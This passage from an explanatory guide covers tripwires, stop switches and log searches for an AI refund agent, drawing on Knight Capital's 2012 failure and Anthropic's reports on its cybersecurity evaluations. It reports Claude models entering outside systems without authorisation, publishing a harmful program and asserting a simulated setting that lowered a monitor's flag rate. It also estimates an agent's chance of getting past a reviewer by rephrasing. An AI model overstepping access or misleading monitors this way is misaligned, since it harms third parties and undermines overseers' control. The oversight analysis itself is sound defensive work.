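The first warnings came 89 minutes before the market opened. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error involving the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

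After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit couldn't block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The screen also sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for such incidents and had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

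#### Who owns an alarm

Knight's emails went to a group of people, none of whom had the job of acting on them. Each of the retailer's tripwires should have a named owner, a deputy, a deadline for responding and a default if nobody responds. If a tripwire pauses the agent, the default should be to keep it paused. The owner also needs the authority to keep it paused even if colleagues complain about the queue.

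An owner can still dismiss a real alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on the exercises the company uses to train its models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed exercises stayed in use too long. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The retailer could require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person read these reasons at the end of the month.

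#### The market access rule

In 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others access to one. This table compares the rule's main requirements, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), with invented equivalents for the refund agent.

| What the broker must do | Equivalent for the refund agent |
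|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total for credit or capital | Block a refund that would take the 24-hour total over $5,000 |
| Reject orders of abnormal price or size, singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates | Block a second refund for the same item, and pause at 15 refunds an hour |
| Send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades | Send each payment to a live log, and alarms to the owner's phone |
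| Keep financial controls under its direct and exclusive control | Let neither the agent nor its seller change the limits |
| Review the controls at least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive | Test every tripwire once a year, and have the head of customer service sign the results |

The first two requirements apply before an order reaches the market. Knight relied on a screen that showed positions after the trades happened.

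The rule alone wasn't enough, since Knight had been subject to it for about a year by then. Knight's first review mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified in writing that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this wording was a drafting error he hadn't noticed.

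Financial controls are a good model for limits on totals and speed, but they are less useful for catching a bad refund issued at a normal time for a normal amount.

### Three blocks in a row

Claude Code has a tripwire for blocked actions. If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to a person, or ends the process if no person is present. The same limits applied in August 2026, when Anthropic made the reviewer the default for many customers.

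False alarms alone will seldom reach the limit of twenty. At Anthropic's measured rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 actions on average to trigger twenty false alarms. Three in a row would be extremely rare if false alarms were independent, but in practice they will cluster, because a blocked agent often tries something similar.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) suggests what the two counts would catch. Anthropic ran the reviewer over records of security tests in which Claude models had entered outside systems without authorisation. It would have blocked 66% of one model's actions, enough to produce three blocks in a row quickly, but only 7% of another's. At that lower rate, three blocks in a row would be unlikely, and the twentieth block would come after nearly 300 actions on average, possibly too late to prevent harm.

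Three attempts may also be too many. If the reviewer misses 17% of oversteps and each attempt is independent, an agent has a 43% chance of getting at least one of three past it (1 − 0.83³). The chance is probably lower if the agent repeats the same request, because the reviewer should give the same verdict, but the agent can rephrase. For an irreversible action, the retailer should hand the decision to a person after the first block.

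The retailer also needs to set a limit based on its own numbers. By the earlier estimates, its reviewer would block about 21 refunds a month, or 0.7 a day, so a limit of twenty a day would almost never trip. A limit of four a day would trip by chance about twice a year. The count should cover all copies of the agent and carry over between sessions, because an agent that starts a new session for each claim would otherwise reset the count every time.

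When Claude Code's tripwire is triggered, the user goes back to approving actions by hand, which Anthropic's testers did badly. Users might pay more attention after three blocks in a row than they do to a routine prompt, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

### Stopping the agent

Yue sent her stop orders to the agent itself. The retailer's stop switch should instead act on the payment system, and any manager should be able to use it from their phone without help from the agent or its seller. Staff should use it before they look for the cause. Knight's team tried to diagnose the fault first, and their attempted repair spread it.

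Blocking payments doesn't stop the agent from writing to customers or starting helpers, so the retailer also has to revoke the agent's credentials. If the login system only stops issuing new tokens, the current one may work for up to another hour. The other systems therefore need to check a list of cancelled tokens before every action. The same command should also stop the agent's helpers and cancel any jobs it has scheduled.

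Suppose the stop takes effect while twelve refunds are under way. Some have reached the card company, some haven't, and nobody knows about a few because the connection closed before the reply came. If staff reissue all twelve, some customers will get two refunds, and if they reissue none, others will get nothing.

Mohammadi's design reduces this confusion by recording each payment in steps. The software reserves the amount against the limit before paying, then confirms the reservation if the payment succeeds or cancels it if it doesn't. After a stop, staff need to check only the reservations that were neither confirmed nor cancelled. Each refund should also have a unique reference number, so the payment system ignores a second request to pay it. Staff should also read the agent's last messages, since it may have promised refunds it never paid.

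Reversal should start with the actions that will soon become irreversible. The retailer may be able to cancel a refund that the bank hasn't sent yet, while writing to customers can wait until next week. Some of the 90 refunds may have been valid, so a clerk has to sort them before asking anyone for money back. The agent shouldn't do the sorting, because whatever caused the bad refunds may also affect its judgement of which ones were bad.

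Stopping the system can also delay customers with valid claims. Sixty claims a day at six minutes each would take a clerk six hours, and customers will wait if nobody is free. A manager who knows that a backlog will build up may hesitate to stop the system, so preparing for a stop includes arranging for somebody to take over the claims.

The retailer should rehearse all this. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, a broker's chief executive bases an annual certificate on periodic tests of the controls. The retailer could have a copy of its agent pay refunds in a test version of the payment system, then measure the time from the alarm to the last payment. At three refunds of $190 a minute, the agent would reach the $5,000 limit in about nine minutes. If staff take longer than that to switch it off, the limit will have stopped the payments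 first.

A rehearsal can itself cause an accident. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A rehearsal should end with a check that everything is back to normal.

### Searching the logs

Tripwires catch only the problems somebody anticipated, so the retailer also has to search its logs for others. Anthropic did this on a very large scale in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic was checking whether Claude had ever reached outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

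Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, since April, although it took only a day to find once Anthropic looked. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had detected anything.

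Anthropic had relied on AI agents to carry out the search quickly, and they also missed the records from one set of tests with internet access. The company found these records in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator that was going to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from that January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of other kinds of tests and of training. A first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

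That is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to test a search well. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The retailer can test its own search more thoroughly by planting fifty invented oversteps in a copy of its logs and counting how many the search finds. It should first list every system that keeps a log, because Anthropic's first search failed by leaving records out.

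Small samples are likely to miss rare incidents. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A weekly sample of refunds can be used to estimate how often the agent makes common mistakes, but software has to check every payment to find the one refund in 100,000 that went to a stranger's card.

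The agent's own explanations can also mislead whoever reads the log. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the most worrying incident, in which the model kept saying that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record. Anthropic had also relied on that reasoning when it wrote in July that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

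Removing the reasoning isn't a complete solution. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the harm the model caused if the model hadn't mentioned it. The retailer could run its monitor twice, with and without the agent's explanations, and have a person check any case that either run flags. This will produce more false alarms, but a few extra cases a week are manageable when nobody is waiting for an answer.

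Even when later review works well, it can't undo much. One of the models put a harmful program on a public software website. The website's automatic checks removed it in less than an hour, long before Anthropic noticed, but 15 computers had already run it. Anthropic has since added a live check to its tests that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet connections, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended its later reviews to most of its other internal use of agents. The false murder tip from July still took about ten weeks to come to light.

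### What an incident should change in the mandate

After its $7.5 million loss in 2011, Knight restricted the operating hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added a line to a checklist. The SEC criticised these changes as too narrow, because they prevented only a repeat of the same accident. Knight hadn't considered whether its other systems could send orders by mistake, and one of them did so ten months later.

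After 90 refunds of $190, the retailer should look for every other permission that has a limit per action but none on the total, rather than just lower the refund limit to $180 per order. If it later lets the agent issue $10 vouchers, it should limit the number per day from the start.

The changes also depend on how the mandate failed. If the agent did something the mandate didn't cover, the retailer needs a new line or a narrower list of permitted actions. If the agent and the head of customer service read a line differently, the line needs rewording and a few test cases. If the line was clear but the software allowed the action anyway, the retailer should fix the permission and leave the wording alone.

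One of the changes in Anthropic's new rules for outside testers would suit most mandates: limits are stated as instructions. Its earlier test prompts falsely stated that Claude had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look. The new wording is "You should not access the internet", which still applies if a connection turns out to be open. Similarly, the retailer should write "do not refund more than $200 per order" instead of "the payment system does not accept refunds over $200".

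The other change is to check that the task is possible, because an agent that can't finish a task within its limits may look for a way around them. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to settle every claim the same day, but the courier's records take two days to arrive. The agent can meet the deadline only by guessing or by finding the records some other way. The mandate should explicitly allow the agent to leave a claim open.

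In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of revision as a regular part of supervision. They argue that people can't usefully approve every step of a busy agent's work, and that some harms become visible only across many steps. They therefore recommend that the principal set rules and escalation conditions in advance, then inspect the logs and the agent's justifications after each job or alarm and refine the rules. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether agents supervised this way overstep less.

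A mandate that gains a rule after every incident will eventually block too much. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that when a system adds up the risk scores from many rules, several low scores can together stop an action that no single rule would stop. Before adopting a new rule, the retailer should test the full set of rules, including the new one, on past refunds and count how many valid refunds it would now block. The new rule should also have an expiry date, like the mandate.

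The agent shouldn't return to its old limits on the day of the fix. The retailer might limit refunds to $25 per order, have a clerk approve each payment, and restart its count of clean refunds.
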